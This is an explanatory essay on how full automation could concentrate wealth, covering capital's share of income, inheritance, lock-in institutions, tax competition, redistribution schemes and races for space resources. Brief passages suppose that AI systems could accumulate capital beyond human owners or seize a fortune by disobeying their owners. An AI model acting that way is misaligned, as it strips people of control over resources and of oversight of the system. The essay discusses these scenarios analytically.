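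Many of the biggest winners from Anthropic's listing were founders and employees, who had earned their shares by working there. Trammell and Patel point out that new companies can slow the growth of inherited fortunes because some of the gains go to people who were not already the richest investors. A fully automated company would not need human founders or employees, so it would not create new fortunes this way. We therefore can't infer from Anthropic's listing how wealth would be distributed after full automation.

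### Why poor countries might stop catching up

Over about the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel attribute this to the many workers in poor countries who could produce much more with better equipment. Poor countries can import that equipment instead of inventing it, although using it well often also requires better schools and institutions.

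Suppose two countries have the same technology, but one has ten times as much capital per worker. With an elasticity of 1 and a capital share of one-third, output per worker is only about 2.2 times as high in the richer country. An extra machine adds about 4.6 times as much output in the poorer country as in the richer one, so investors have good reason to build there.

If machines could produce everything by themselves, the richer country would produce ten times as much per person. An extra machine would add the same output in either country, so the poorer country's workers would no longer attract investment. If both countries grew at the same percentage rate, the tenfold difference would remain.

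Countries with valuable natural resources might still catch up. American companies are already building data centres in the Gulf states because of their oil. But natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's. Trammell and Patel expect resources' share of income to stay low for a long time, then approach 100% if robots and solar panels eventually fill the available space. Poor countries could then benefit greatly if they still owned their land and minerals.

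### Whether labour's share would fall to zero

The economist Brian Albrecht objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that capital's share of income may rise but still stop well short of 100%. Labour's share can fall to zero if machines become perfect substitutes for people, leaving people with no comparative advantage in anything. It can also fall to zero if people still have some useful work but capital keeps growing without limit.

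Capital can grow without limit only if investors keep earning enough to make saving worthwhile. Their return has to compensate them for waiting to spend their money, perhaps 3% to 5% a year, and for the value their machines lose. AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year because rapid progress quickly makes it obsolete. Adding 3% for waiting gives a minimum return of 33% a year. Albrecht argues that every additional machine would have to earn at least that much forever, however many machines already existed.

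The formula for output shows how demanding this condition can be. If the elasticity is 2, a is 1/3 and capital starts out worth one year's output, an extra unit of capital initially adds 33% of its value to output each year. This return falls as capital accumulates, but never below about 11%. If investors need a return of 8%, accumulation never stops and the capital share approaches 100%. If they need 15%, capital stops growing at about 33 times its initial level, with a capital share of about 74%. If they need 33%, accumulation stops almost immediately.

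Better technology could raise the minimum return that machines produce. If the same inputs produced three times as much output, the 11% floor would rise to 33%. Machines also become obsolete more slowly when progress slows. A machine that wears out at 5% a year and never becomes obsolete would need to return only about 8% to satisfy an investor whose impatience is 3%. Albrecht's high required return may therefore apply more to a period of rapid progress than to the very long run. Even in the long run, shortages of land or energy could still stop capital from growing.

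If Albrecht is right, labour's remaining share of income would matter a great deal to workers, but income inequality could still be extreme. Suppose everyone earned the same wage and capital income had a Gini coefficient of 0.9. The coefficient for all income would then be the capital share multiplied by 0.9. At a capital share of 70%, it would be 0.63, equal to South Africa's record. At 80%, it would be 0.72, higher than in any country today.

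Before full automation, AI could narrow the wage gap between workers by displacing people in high-income jobs. *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund working paper (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), modelled how AI affects households with different jobs and savings. AI may also make many high earners more productive, and they are better placed to benefit from higher returns on capital. A lawyer who loses income from work might gain more from shares, while a cleaner with no savings is affected only through wages.

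Albrecht also doubts that taxing capital would help workers. If savers insist on a 4% return after tax, a 20% tax means investments must earn 5% before tax. People then build fewer machines, and wages fall because each worker has less equipment. A worldwide tax would stop investors from moving their money abroad, but they could still save less.

This conclusion depends on savers always demanding the same return. In Moll and colleagues' model, people save more only if they expect a higher return, so a tax would fall partly on owners. Albrecht's concern about wages would also matter less once most people no longer lived on them. A tax might slow growth and still make incomes more equal if the government gave the proceeds to people with little capital.

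### Whether people would still pay for human work

People may still want other people to do certain things, however good machines become. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, technology analyst Ben Thompson expects the desire for human company, art and romance to create work, because part of the value lies in who does it. He also points out that the share of Americans working in farming fell from 81% in 1810 to about 1% two centuries later, and that new jobs emerged that nobody in 1810 could have imagined, including his own as a podcaster.

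That history is reassuring mainly if people keep finding work that machines can't do as well or that customers don't want machines to do. Trammell and Patel accept that some activities, such as sport, might stay human, but they focus on whether customers regard a machine's version as a reasonably close substitute. If so, spending on human work can fall to a tiny part of the total. Otherwise, people will spend a growing part of their rising incomes on human work as everything else gets cheaper, and labour's share could even rise.

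Saving could keep labour's share small even if people strongly preferred work done by humans. Suppose capital owners saved 95% of their income and spent half of the rest on services from other people. Workers would receive 2.5% of the owners' income directly. If workers spent all their wages, with half going to each other's services, their total earnings would rise to about 5% of the owners' income. Labour's share would stay small unless most of the owners' investments also employed people.

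Wages from such work might be very unequal too. One popular podcaster can reach millions of listeners, while most podcasters earn little. Care and companionship would spread income more widely, because one person can look after only a few others at a time.

Thompson also doubts that people would need to own robots if machines could satisfy every material desire. Cheap goods might make everyone comfortable even if one person owned almost everything, so this is a reason not to worry about extreme inequality rather than a reason to doubt that it will happen.

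### Whether people would own the capital at all

Trammell and Patel's argument may predict inequality between the wrong groups. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, writes that the argument assumes humanity survives and stays in control of its future. It also assumes that people own most capital, invest sensibly even though AI systems are far more intelligent, and keep their property rights on any scale. If all of this holds, and if returns favour the rich and there is little redistribution, Mowshowitz thinks ever-growing inequality follows from basic mathematics, but he doesn't expect such a world to exist.

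His main objection is that AI systems might end up with the capital. If they could own property, the ones instructed to earn the highest returns would reinvest almost everything, and their wealth would outgrow that of human owners. An AI-owned fund growing at 30% a year would overtake human wealth growing at 20% in about 57 years, even if it started with 1% of the total.

A reader commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay explains how automation might concentrate wealth without theft. Rapid change would create new kinds of capital, and AI systems would know more about them than people would. For example, a pension fund that owned shares in all of today's large companies might lose most of its value if new AI-run companies replaced them and never offered it shares.

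The law might prevent this by allowing only people to own property. An AI system would then be part of somebody's capital, however well it invested. But Zvi thinks such systems would have difficulty doing business without owning property. He mentions a proposal from Assadi to give them property rights, partly so that they have a stake in the legal system. A ban on AI systems owning property might also have little effect if a wealthy person set up a foundation, put AI systems in charge and told them to reinvest its income forever. A human would have chosen the foundation's purpose, but no human would receive the money or decide how to use it.

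Human property rights might also fail more directly. Both Mowshowitz and Thompson doubt that today's property law would survive such a large change in technology. Governments have often seized property and changed the rules of ownership, and a claim to another galaxy would be worth little if nobody could enforce it. Owners of capital could be certain of keeping it only if they also controlled the armed forces.

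## What could make extreme inequality permanent

If automation made a few families enormously rich, their descendants might still lose the money. Wars and plagues have broken up many large fortunes, and careless heirs have spent others. Much of this happened because owners died or the rich needed other people's labour, and advanced AI could change both.

### What has reduced inequality in the past

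The historian Walter Scheidel argued in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that only four kinds of violent shock have ever reduced inequality on a large scale: wars that mobilise whole populations, revolutions that transform a society, the collapse of states, and deadly plagues. During the Second World War, for example, Scheidel told Stanford's news service that the US government raised taxes massively and intervened in the economy to support the war effort, which helped workers and hurt the top 1%. State collapse reduces inequality because, although everyone gets poorer, the rich have more to lose.

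The Black Death killed about half of Europe's population between 1347 and 1352. According to Guido Alfani's *Epidemics, inequality and poverty in preindustrial and early industrial times*, the Gini coefficient for wealth in the Tuscan city of Prato fell from 0.703 in 1325 to 0.487 in 1356. Workers had become scarce, so their wages rose and more of them could afford property. Prato's coefficient began rising again in the 1370s and peaked at 0.743 in 1402, but during the fifteenth century it tended to settle below its pre-plague level. In the village of Santa Maria Impruneta, the coefficient fell from 0.556 to 0.357 and stayed below its old level until at least the eighteenth century.

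Alfani (2024), in *Inequality in history*, traced inequality over about seven centuries in the Western countries with the longest records. Inequality rose almost continuously, except in the century or so after the Black Death and between the start of the First World War and the mid-1970s. This fits Scheidel's thesis, although two episodes are limited evidence for a general rule.

Scheidel also considered peaceful remedies, including land reform, debt relief, democracy and education, and concluded that they either had little lasting effect or followed one of the violent shocks. Hoyer (2018), in *Pulling a Little Optimism Out of a Very Grim Account*, objected that Scheidel collected many cases that fit the theory without properly explaining those that don't. Inequality fell sharply in Portugal during the Second World War, although the country largely escaped the violence. It also fell for a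 while in several Latin American countries in the 1950s and 1960s, without any recent catastrophe. He also argued that Scheidel judged each peaceful reform separately, although several reforms sustained together for decades might achieve much more.

The economist Daniel Waldenström (2024) disputes the thesis more directly in *Wealth and History*, arguing that wealth became more equally distributed in the West mainly because ordinary households acquired more of it, and that lasting equality did not require wars or progressive taxes. According to the Independent Institute's review of his book *Richer and More Equal*, housing and funded pensions made up about a quarter of wealth in 1890 and nearly three-quarters in 2010.

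Waldenström's history is more hopeful than Scheidel's, but it may be no more reassuring about full automation, because most households bought their homes and built up their pensions out of wages. If wages became a tiny part of all income, people who started without capital would have very little to save.

Plague and war also reduced inequality largely by giving workers more bargaining power. If machines did nearly everything, the death of half of humanity would not leave employers short of workers. A government that fought with machines would need less cooperation from millions of soldiers and factory workers. War could still destroy a rich person's factories, but a single owner might win and take whatever survived. Revolutions and state collapse depend less on wages, but both would be harder to bring about if automated police and soldiers obeyed their commanders whatever the public thought.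 A cyberattack that disabled those machines might still bring down the state.

Economic growth has also raised the maximum possible inequality. People need some minimum income to survive, so an elite can take only what is left over. If s is the subsistence income and m is the average income, a very small elite can push the Gini coefficient to about 1 − s/m. This limit is 0.5 when the average income is twice subsistence and 0.99 when it is a hundred times subsistence. Hoyer reports that Scheidel concluded early farming societies were about as unequal as they could be. In a very rich automated economy, the need to keep people alive would barely limit inequality.

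### Inheritance, long lives and trusts

The Black Death also reduced inequality by breaking up estates. In many parts of Europe, families divided property among several heirs, so a wave of deaths split large holdings into small ones. Survivors who inherited more land than they could farm offered it for sale, just when poorer people had more money to buy it.

In 1630, plague killed about 35% of the population of northern Italy, but Alfani finds that wealth inequality there kept growing. He explained in an interview with the CUNY Graduate Center (2022) that the richest families had prepared for such a disaster by arranging for the bulk of an estate to pass to the next generation undivided. The 1630 plague was less deadly than the Black Death, which may partly explain why inequality fell after the Black Death but not after 1630. Still, the comparison suggests that a change in inheritance rules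 can protect large fortunes even from a catastrophe.

Very long lives would have a similar effect, because they would postpone the division of estates. Suppose every owner divides a fortune equally among four heirs. If this happens every 30 years, the fortune must grow about 4.7% a year faster than the world's total wealth for each heir to have as large a share of it as the parent did. If owners live so long that this happens only every 300 years, an advantage of less than 0.5% a year is enough, and an owner who never died would need none.

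Heirs can also squander a fortune. Trammell and Patel think that in an automated world, this would become the only limit on how long a family fortune lasted. Someone who wastes an inheritance today can get a job, and their children may do well through education. Without wages, neither the spender nor the children could recover, so families would have a strong reason to stop their heirs from overspending.

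The young would depend on their parents' generosity in other ways too. People now save part of their wages when young and live on those savings in old age. Without wages, a child's eventual wealth would depend on how much the parents had per child and what fraction they passed on. Trammell and Patel point out that if parents lived much longer and gave nothing away before they died, a person might be many times richer in the last few decades of life than in all the years before.

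Trusts can already hold money for descendants without letting them spend it quickly. Fee tails, which restricted an heir's power to sell the family estate, made this even easier until most Western countries abolished them one to two centuries ago. Charitable foundations can also last for generations, although American law generally requires them to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. A foundation that spends only this minimum stays about the same size if it earns 5% a year, but would grow by about 25% a year if it earned 30%.

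Human trustees can take bribes or decide that the founder's wishes no longer make sense. An AI trustee might follow fixed instructions indefinitely, and Trammell and Patel think it may be much easier to commit an AI agent to a policy than to commit a person to one. But a future legislature could still override the trust if it could enforce its decision, just as the countries that abolished fee tails overruled the wishes of people long dead.

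There would probably also be few new founders to displace old fortunes. Newcomers might still catch up by finding unowned resources, most of which are in space. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom warned of a first-come-first-served race for them, in which those who devoted everything to expansion would reach them before those who spent some of their wealth on enjoying life.

A head start in claiming resources in space may matter less if later spacecraft are faster. If all spacecraft travel at the same speed, a fleet that leaves a year early reaches every star a year early. But if the first fleet travels at 98% of the speed of light and the second at 99%, the second overtakes it about 97 light-years from Earth, a tiny distance compared with the size of the galaxy. The early claimant would keep resources beyond that distance only if later fleets could not travel much faster, or if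 it could stop them from leaving.

### Preserving one set of goals for millions of years

Trusts and property claims last only as long as someone enforces them. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AGI could make enforcement last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Lock-in means making some feature of society last for a very long time. An institution might lock in a rule that one family receives 90% of all resources, or a rule that everyone receives the same. Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that such an institution is technically feasible, and leave open how likely anyone is to build one.

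Their report added detail that earlier discussions lacked. The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky had used lock-in to argue that this century could be the most important in history. But in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case and called his own main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

A long-lasting institution needs a reliable record of its goals. Computers can store several copies of a record, compare them regularly and correct any that differ from the majority. Suppose there are three copies, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a particular bit wrong between checks. If the errors are independent, the chance that two copies are wrong at once is about three in a trillion. More copies reduce the risk further.

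Written goals can be ambiguous, so the institution could also store minds that understand them. These might be AI systems familiar with the founders' wishes, or computer emulations of the founders' brains. When a new question came up, the institution could run one of these minds and ask it.

The institution also needs AI systems that pursue its goals. This requires solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think this is possible with enough investment. Human institutions change as members die and their successors reinterpret the rules, but AI systems need not die, and the institution could restart them from a stored version if their goals began to drift. The institution could also have several older systems test a new one before giving it power.

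Bostrom suggested similar precautions in 2004. People who wanted to modify their own minds could first give trusted agents, such as copies of themselves, the power to reverse any change that made their values worse. A singleton could send out space colonists with a built-in desire to obey its basic laws and to pass that desire on to any successors they made. It could make its checks stricter as technology improved, so that the chance of disobedience kept falling.

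The checks would have to be very reliable. An institution that replaced its AI systems once a century would do so 10,000 times in a million years. If each replacement had a one-in-10,000 chance of corrupting the institution's goals, the goals would have only about a 37% chance of surviving all of them. Raising that to 99% would require a failure rate of about one in a million per replacement. The risk would be much lower if the institution improved its checks over time. If the risk started at 1% and halved with every replacement, the total risk would stay below 2% however long the institution lasted.

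Finally, the institution has to survive disasters and enemies. Copies of it on many planets could rebuild whatever an asteroid or nuclear explosion destroyed. Human or AI rebels would be harder to defend against because they could adapt to its defences. The claim that lock-in could last millions of years therefore applies to an institution that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to create and equip to defend itself. The main threats to such an institution would come from outside, such as a powerful alien civilisation.

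This last condition makes the argument apply less directly to extreme inequality, because most of the world's powers are unlikely to agree freely to give nearly everything to one of them. But they might agree to divide everything among themselves and leave out the rest of humanity, or one party might gain a decisive strategic advantage and then impose its own terms.

The technical argument could also fail. Comparing copies catches accidental damage, but it can't catch a mistake in the original that every AI system shares, such as a flaw in how it understands its goals. Restarting systems from old versions prevents drift, but the institution still has to learn about new technology and new dangers, and learning may change how it interprets its goals. A founder's emulation might also have no clear opinion about a world a million years older than the one it remembers.

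### Why equal shares might not stay equal

Even if everyone started with the same wealth, rapid population growth could make shares very unequal again. It could also drive average income down to subsistence.

Bostrom argued that incomes have risen over the past two centuries partly because humans reproduce slowly and mostly don't try to have as many children as possible. One exception was the Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposed birth control, whose women averaged about nine children each in the mid-twentieth century. An uploaded human mind could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would need no childhood, so the number of uploads could double in days or less.

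Resources cannot grow that quickly for long. Even if a civilisation expanded in every direction at the speed of light, the radius of the sphere it reached would grow in proportion to time, so the volume would grow only with the cube of time. A population that keeps doubling would eventually outgrow the resources in that sphere. The table compares resources that grow with the cube of time to a population that doubles every year, with both set to 1 in the first year.

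| Year | Resources | Population | Resources per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 64 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 512 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 1,728 | 2,048 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 8,000 | 524,288 | 0.015 |
| 30 | 27,000 | 536,870,912 | 0.00005 |

Resources per head rise eightfold at first, so a few years of growing prosperity would not show that the danger had passed. Slower population growth would delay the fall but not prevent it. If the population doubled once a century, the figures would be the same, with the first column measured in centuries.

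How society provides for new people affects who becomes poor. Suppose 100 people have one unit of wealth each, and one of them makes copies that double every year for ten years. There are then 1,024 copies and 99 other people. If society keeps sharing all wealth equally, everyone has about 0.09 units, and the copies together hold 91% of the total. If the copies instead divide only the original person's wealth, each gets less than a thousandth of a unit, while the other 99 people keep everything they had. In that case, the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to about 0.90, even though no one has stolen anything or earned a higher return.

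Bostrom discussed this choice in *Superintelligence* (2014). If every new person received resources from a common pool, the population would tend to grow until resources ran short, because the people who reproduced most would make up a growing share of it. Having parents provide for their offspring from their own wealth would remove the incentive that a common pool gives them to have more children. But as the example shows, it could leave some lineages desperately poor.

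Ordinary families now face a similar trade-off, since having more children usually leaves each child a smaller inheritance. Trammell and Patel note that if governments permanently capped the gap between the highest and the middle income, the future could belong to the people with the most children.

A guaranteed minimum income would not solve the problem either. Bostrom warned that a programme guaranteeing an income to uploads would soon go bankrupt if they could reproduce freely. If the programme initially cost 1% of output, the number of uploads doubled every week, and the economy doubled every year, then within seven weeks it would cost more than the economy's entire output.

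However, copies need computers, which somebody has to build and pay for. That would slow growth well before the population reached the figures in the table, and owners of computers might refuse to run copies that could not pay. The problem also depends on uploads or AI systems having a claim to income. If the law treated them as property, extra copies would add to their owners' capital and need no income of their own. People who owned enough capital could stay rich as long as they kept their property, but human wages might fall to the cost of running a digital worker, which could be less than a human needs to buy food.

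Bostrom's larger concern in the 2004 paper was the kind of beings that would win this competition. In one scenario, uploads hire specialised modules to do more and more of their thinking, including decisions about their own lives, because the modules are more efficient, until no conscious minds remain. In another, workers stay conscious but give up friendship, art and play, because anyone who spends time on them falls behind. He argued that we have no good reason to be confident that evolution will avoid these outcomes, though he did not predict that either would happen.

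People who valued such things could not rely on their existing wealth alone to preserve them. More powerful competitors might rob them or get laws changed in their own favour. Their descendants' values might also change. If 1% of each generation came to care only about growth and nobody changed back, about 37% would still have the original values after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500. Although millions of people might want others like themselves to exist in the distant future, each would be tempted to leave the cost to everyone else. A country that tried to protect leisure through taxes and subsidies could fall behind countries that did not, so Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run.

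### What could undo entrenched inequality

To keep most of the world's wealth, a group of people would have to hold on to their property, avoid defeat in war, continue to want the wealth and stay in control of their AI systems. If each of these conditions had an independent 1% chance of failing in any century, there would be a 50% chance that at least one would fail within about 1,700 years, which is far shorter than the millions of years in the lock-in argument.

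A government could take the owners' property through taxes or seizure. It would need to control the armed forces and act before the owners could buy or build automated forces of their own. Taking their property wouldn't necessarily reduce inequality, because a dictator could seize every private fortune and keep it all.

War might give weaker parties a chance to bargain. Bostrom doubted that a future war over resources would have only two sides, and thought rival coalitions might compete for the support of people who had not yet joined one. If advanced minds could prove they were permanently committed to an alliance, people who joined the winning side might be guaranteed a share forever. But a coalition would have little reason to make such offers to people with no wealth, weapons or useful skills.

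Owners might also change their minds about keeping their wealth. Someone who lived for thousands of years could lose interest in being rich, and an heir could give a fortune away. This would be harder if owners gave an AI trustee fixed instructions, or decided early on to prevent their own values from changing. A few generous owners might make little lasting difference if the others kept reinvesting nearly everything.

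AI systems that protect a fortune could end up owning it, either by disobeying their owners or by investing more successfully than them. Wealth might then be more equal among humans, but only because machines owned nearly all of it.

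## What a singleton could do to the distribution

Governments can tax the rich, but owners of capital can often avoid the tax by investing in another country. A singleton could tax capital wherever its owners put it. It could also decide who got land and resources in space, guarantee everyone a minimum income, and limit how fast people or digital minds multiplied.

Ordinary states have weaker versions of a singleton's powers to change who gets what. How much a singleton would add depends on how much competition between states weakens their powers and whether they could agree to end that competition.

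### Tax competition

Suppose two countries each contain capital that earns $100 billion a year, and both tax this income at 40%, so each collects $40 billion. If one country cuts its rate to 30% and all the capital moves there, it collects $60 billion and the other collects nothing. The other can win the capital back by cutting its rate to 20%. If this continues until both charge 5%, each collects $5 billion, although both would have preferred to stay at 40%.

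Most equipment never moves, but Trammell and Patel point out that owners can get the same result more slowly by building their next factory somewhere else. In their example, an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One country raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment into the other. They estimate that the low-tax country would have twice as much capital after around a decade if the return is 5% a year, and after one year if it is 100%.

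The exact times depend on where the investor reinvests the returns. Suppose the investor starts with 100 in each country and reinvests all returns in the low-tax one. If nothing wears out, the high-tax country keeps its 100, so the low-tax country has twice as much once the total has grown from 200 to 300. That takes 8.3 years at a 5% annual return and about seven months at 100%. After a full year at 100%, the low-tax country has three times as much as the high-tax one.

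Machines do wear out, and the investor can replace them in the low-tax country. If r is the yearly return after depreciation and d is the share of capital that wears out each year, the time t in years satisfies:

((1 + r) / (1 − d))^t = 1.5

| Capital that wears out each year | Time at a 5% return | Time at a 100% return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 years | 7 months |
| 10% | 2.6 years | 6 months |
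| 30% | 1 year | 5 months |

Economists used to assume that capital lost 5% to 10% of its value a year. If most capital lost 30% a year, as AI chips do, a country that raised its tax could have half as much capital as its rival within a year, even at a return of 5%.

Automation would make capital more mobile in other ways. A robot factory could go almost anywhere because it wouldn't need workers with the right skills nearby, as factories do now. New technology might also let owners put large amounts of capital in international waters or in space, where no country could tax it.

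Large countries can currently pressure tax havens. In 2010, the United States passed a law imposing a 30% tax on payments from America to foreign banks that didn't report their American customers. This got Switzerland to abandon its banking secrecy. Such pressure works partly because havens have few people and therefore small economies. Trammell and Patel warn that after full automation, a haven might attract enough capital to outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it.

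### What a single tax authority would gain and lose

If one authority taxed capital at the same rate everywhere, owners would gain nothing by moving it. Some owners might save less, as Albrecht warned, and even those who saved the same fraction of their income would have less to invest. Less investment would slow growth in an automated economy, which would grow mainly by building more machines.

Suppose the world's capital starts at 100 and earns 30% a year. Owners invest 90% of what they have left after tax, and the authority gives the tax revenue to people who own nothing and spend all of it.

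| Tax on capital income | Yearly growth | Paid to non-owners in the first year | Paid to non-owners 20 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 24.3% | 3 | 233 |
| 50% | 13.5% | 15 | 189 |

Non-owners get more from the 50% tax for almost 18 years, and more from the 10% tax after that. A singleton would therefore still have to choose whether to help non-owners more now or later. Redistribution would slow growth less if the recipients invested some of the money, but Trammell and Patel expect it to slow growth even then if large fortunes earn higher returns than small ones. Bostrom warned that some kinds of singleton would add costly layers of bureaucracy.

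Taxing large inheritances probably does less to discourage saving than taxing living owners, because about half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. However, an inheritance tax would raise little revenue if owners stopped dying.

A state could tax land without a singleton's help, because the tax doesn't reduce the amount of land and landlords can't move their land abroad. But if an acre earns $100 a year in rent, nobody will want to own it once the tax exceeds $100. A tax on all natural resources could therefore raise no more than their share of world income, about 5%.

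An authority could also make rich people spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American law already requires of charitable foundations. This would stop the wealth of the people who save most from outgrowing everyone else's. Trammell and Patel add that poor people might instead need a maximum on spending, so that they didn't use up the only assets they and their heirs would ever have.

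### Which taxes to rely on as wages decline

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue that governments should rely first on taxing labour, then consumption, and finally the capital of AI systems.

Governments now depend heavily on taxing wages. In their model, the most that a labour tax can raise, as a share of output, is:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the capital share and ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 50% of output when the capital share is one-third, but less than 10% when the capital share is 90%.

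Korinek and Lockwood would replace this revenue with a consumption tax, because one with a constant rate does not penalise people for waiting to spend. Suppose two people each have $100 and can earn 10% a year. One spends it now, and the other waits ten years and has $259. A consumption tax that takes half of all spending halves what each can buy. A 50% tax on capital income takes nothing from the first person but leaves the second with $163, or 37% less. The consumption tax works like a one-time charge on existing wealth, so it can redistribute without discouraging saving.

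This stops working if the owners of AI spend almost nothing on themselves and reinvest the rest, or if AI systems use the resources for their own purposes. To study that case, Korinek and Lockwood imagine an AI entity that owns all capital, while people live entirely on the tax it pays. Taxing too much now leaves less capital to tax later, just as cutting too many trees now leaves less timber to cut later. In the simplest version, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which is about 4%.

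The 4% tax falls on the whole stock of capital, not just the year's gain. If 100 units grow to 120, the tax takes 4.8, which is 24% of the gain. The best rate depends on how quickly people lose interest in extra consumption as they get richer. Under another standard assumption about this, the best rate is about 11%, which takes 63% of the gain.

A consumption tax does little to change who owns capital. Someone who reinvests 99% of their income pays tax only on the other 1%, and their fortune keeps growing. Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving. But if large fortunes earn higher returns, capital would still end up completely concentrated. They prefer to tax capital, even though this would slow growth, because they want to spread power as well as income.

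### Ways to share the income from capital

Once an authority has raised the money, it has to decide what to give people. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares the main proposals by how much control they give people over the capital itself.

| Scheme | What people receive | Who controls the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Regular cash | Private owners, subject to tax and regulation |
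| Universal basic services | Free food, housing, healthcare and so on | Not specified by the scheme |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Cash or services paid for by dividends | The state, as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares and the dividends | Citizens, as shareholders |

Alaska's sovereign wealth fund pays cash to residents, while Norway's helps to pay for public services.

Control matters because a basic income depends on the state continuing to pay it, and people whose work nobody needs could not go on strike if the payments stopped. But rich countries already support many people who do little paid work, especially the elderly, so a basic income could continue too. Trammell and Ho also point out that people who wanted more security could use their basic income to buy shares.

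The state might still do better to give people shares directly. Many people might save too little because they are used to always being able to get a job. Widespread ownership could also protect everyone from a few owners with too much political influence, a benefit that individual buyers would have little reason to consider. And a large public fund might earn higher returns than millions of small investors could separately.

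Shares would protect people less under a singleton. With ordinary states, a shareholder can keep receiving dividends when a company moves abroad to avoid tax. A singleton would tax the company wherever it moved, but it could also cancel the shares. Trammell and Ho describe the more extreme idea of giving every citizen a device that can shut down some valuable piece of equipment. If citizens could use these devices to force a world government to back down, it would no longer be supreme, and so would no longer be a singleton.

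Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare how well such policies would reduce inequality. In their model, output depends on physical capital, including computers and robots, and on thinking, which humans or AI software can do. Once software can do all the thinking, thinking becomes abundant because software is easy to copy, but somebody still has to build each machine. Because physical capital and thinking are gross complements, nearly all income then goes to the owners of machines.

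Universal basic capital does best in this comparison, because it spreads ownership as well as income. Recipients must not be able to trade their shares, or ownership would become concentrated again. A tax on capital that pays for a basic income can make incomes just as equal, but it leaves ownership unchanged. Taxes on energy, land and consumption have weaker effects. A tax on the output of AI software does worst, since software eventually earns almost none of the income.

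If all income comes from capital and the authority pays out the proceeds of a capital tax equally, a 50% tax halves the Gini coefficient. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.42, the current American figure before redistribution, would take a tax of about 56%.

The basic income would also have to rise with the economy. If average income grew by 27% a year, a fixed payment that started at half the average income would be worth less than 5% of it after ten years. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby for slower increases. Their model doesn't specify how people decide what to save, so it cannot show how much each policy would slow growth.

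*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about software. In its simulation, the lasting profits come from licence fees that countries pay to foreign owners of AI. Taxes on companies, robots and AI output mostly miss these fees, and only a tax collected where the customer is can reach them. The disagreement is partly about competition. If many companies offer equally good software, its price should fall and the owners of machines should earn most of the income. But a few companies will continue to earn a large share if they can keep charging for the best software.

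In Wossnig's simulation, if a country imports its AI, ownership of its capital also gradually moves abroad. Taxing its residents' wealth doesn't help, since the new owners live elsewhere. A singleton could tax those owners directly and give the money to people in the importing country.

To keep a guaranteed income affordable, a singleton could require anyone who copies a digital mind to give the copy enough capital to live on. If only a single state required this, its residents might make their copies abroad. Bostrom suggested more broadly that a singleton could reshape the population's "fitness function", meaning that it could change which traits lead to the most descendants.

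### The race for resources in space

*Burning the Cosmic Commons*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), models the kind of wasteful space race that Bostrom wanted a singleton to prevent. In his model, colonists send out spacecraft called seeds. Each surviving seed settles at an "oasis", such as a star, builds up resources there and launches more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights over empty oases, so whoever reaches one first keeps it.

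If a colony launches N seeds and one in A survives the trip, the colony has N/A surviving descendants on average. Suppose one in 1,000 seeds survives. A colony that waits until it can launch 2,000 seeds has two descendants on average. A colony that launches sooner, with 1,000 seeds, has only one, but that one is further ahead. After many generations, the colonists at the frontier are descended from those who used every spare resource to spread faster, and N/A has fallen to 1. Each colony grows enormously, spends everything on seeds, and on average loses all but one of them.

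In Hanson's model, colonists leave large amounts of resources untouched behind the frontier, because those who fall behind hurry to catch up and don't stop for slow projects. The model's result requires colonists to have varied or changeable values, enough independence to act on them, and enough time for the fastest to take over the frontier.

Sandberg (2018) argues in *Space races* that a civilisation could send probes directly to distant galaxies instead of hopping from star to star. Colonisation would then take few generations, so selection would have less time to favour the colonists who used the most resources.

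A singleton could prevent a wasteful race by enforcing property rights, but it would have to start early. Property rights would slow colonisation, so anyone who ignored them could get ahead. In an email reply, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) estimated that the resources needed to catch such colonists rise roughly exponentially with their lead. If each extra light-year multiplied the resources needed by ten, a lead of three light-years would multiply them by 1,000. Hanson (2008) wrote that behaviour at the frontier would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinated during "a crucial era".

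Stopping the waste would not settle who gets the resources. Suppose ten groups race for 100 units and use up 90 of them in the process, leaving each group with one. A singleton that prevented the race could give every group ten units, or it could give 91 to one group and one to each of the others. The second split would leave no group worse off than the race would, but its Gini coefficient would be 0.81.

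Without a singleton, even a race that wasted little could end very unequally. In Sandberg's calculations, a group that uses a fraction f of its resources to build probes and the rest to power them can reach a speed of c√(1 − f²), where c is the speed of light. Suppose two groups have 60 and 40 units of resources, and each spends 20 on building identical probes. The richer group's probes travel at 94% of the speed of light and the poorer group's at 87%, so the richer group reaches a star 1,000 light-years away about 94 years earlier. It arrives first at every other star too, and so gets all the resources in space despite starting with only 60% of those at home.

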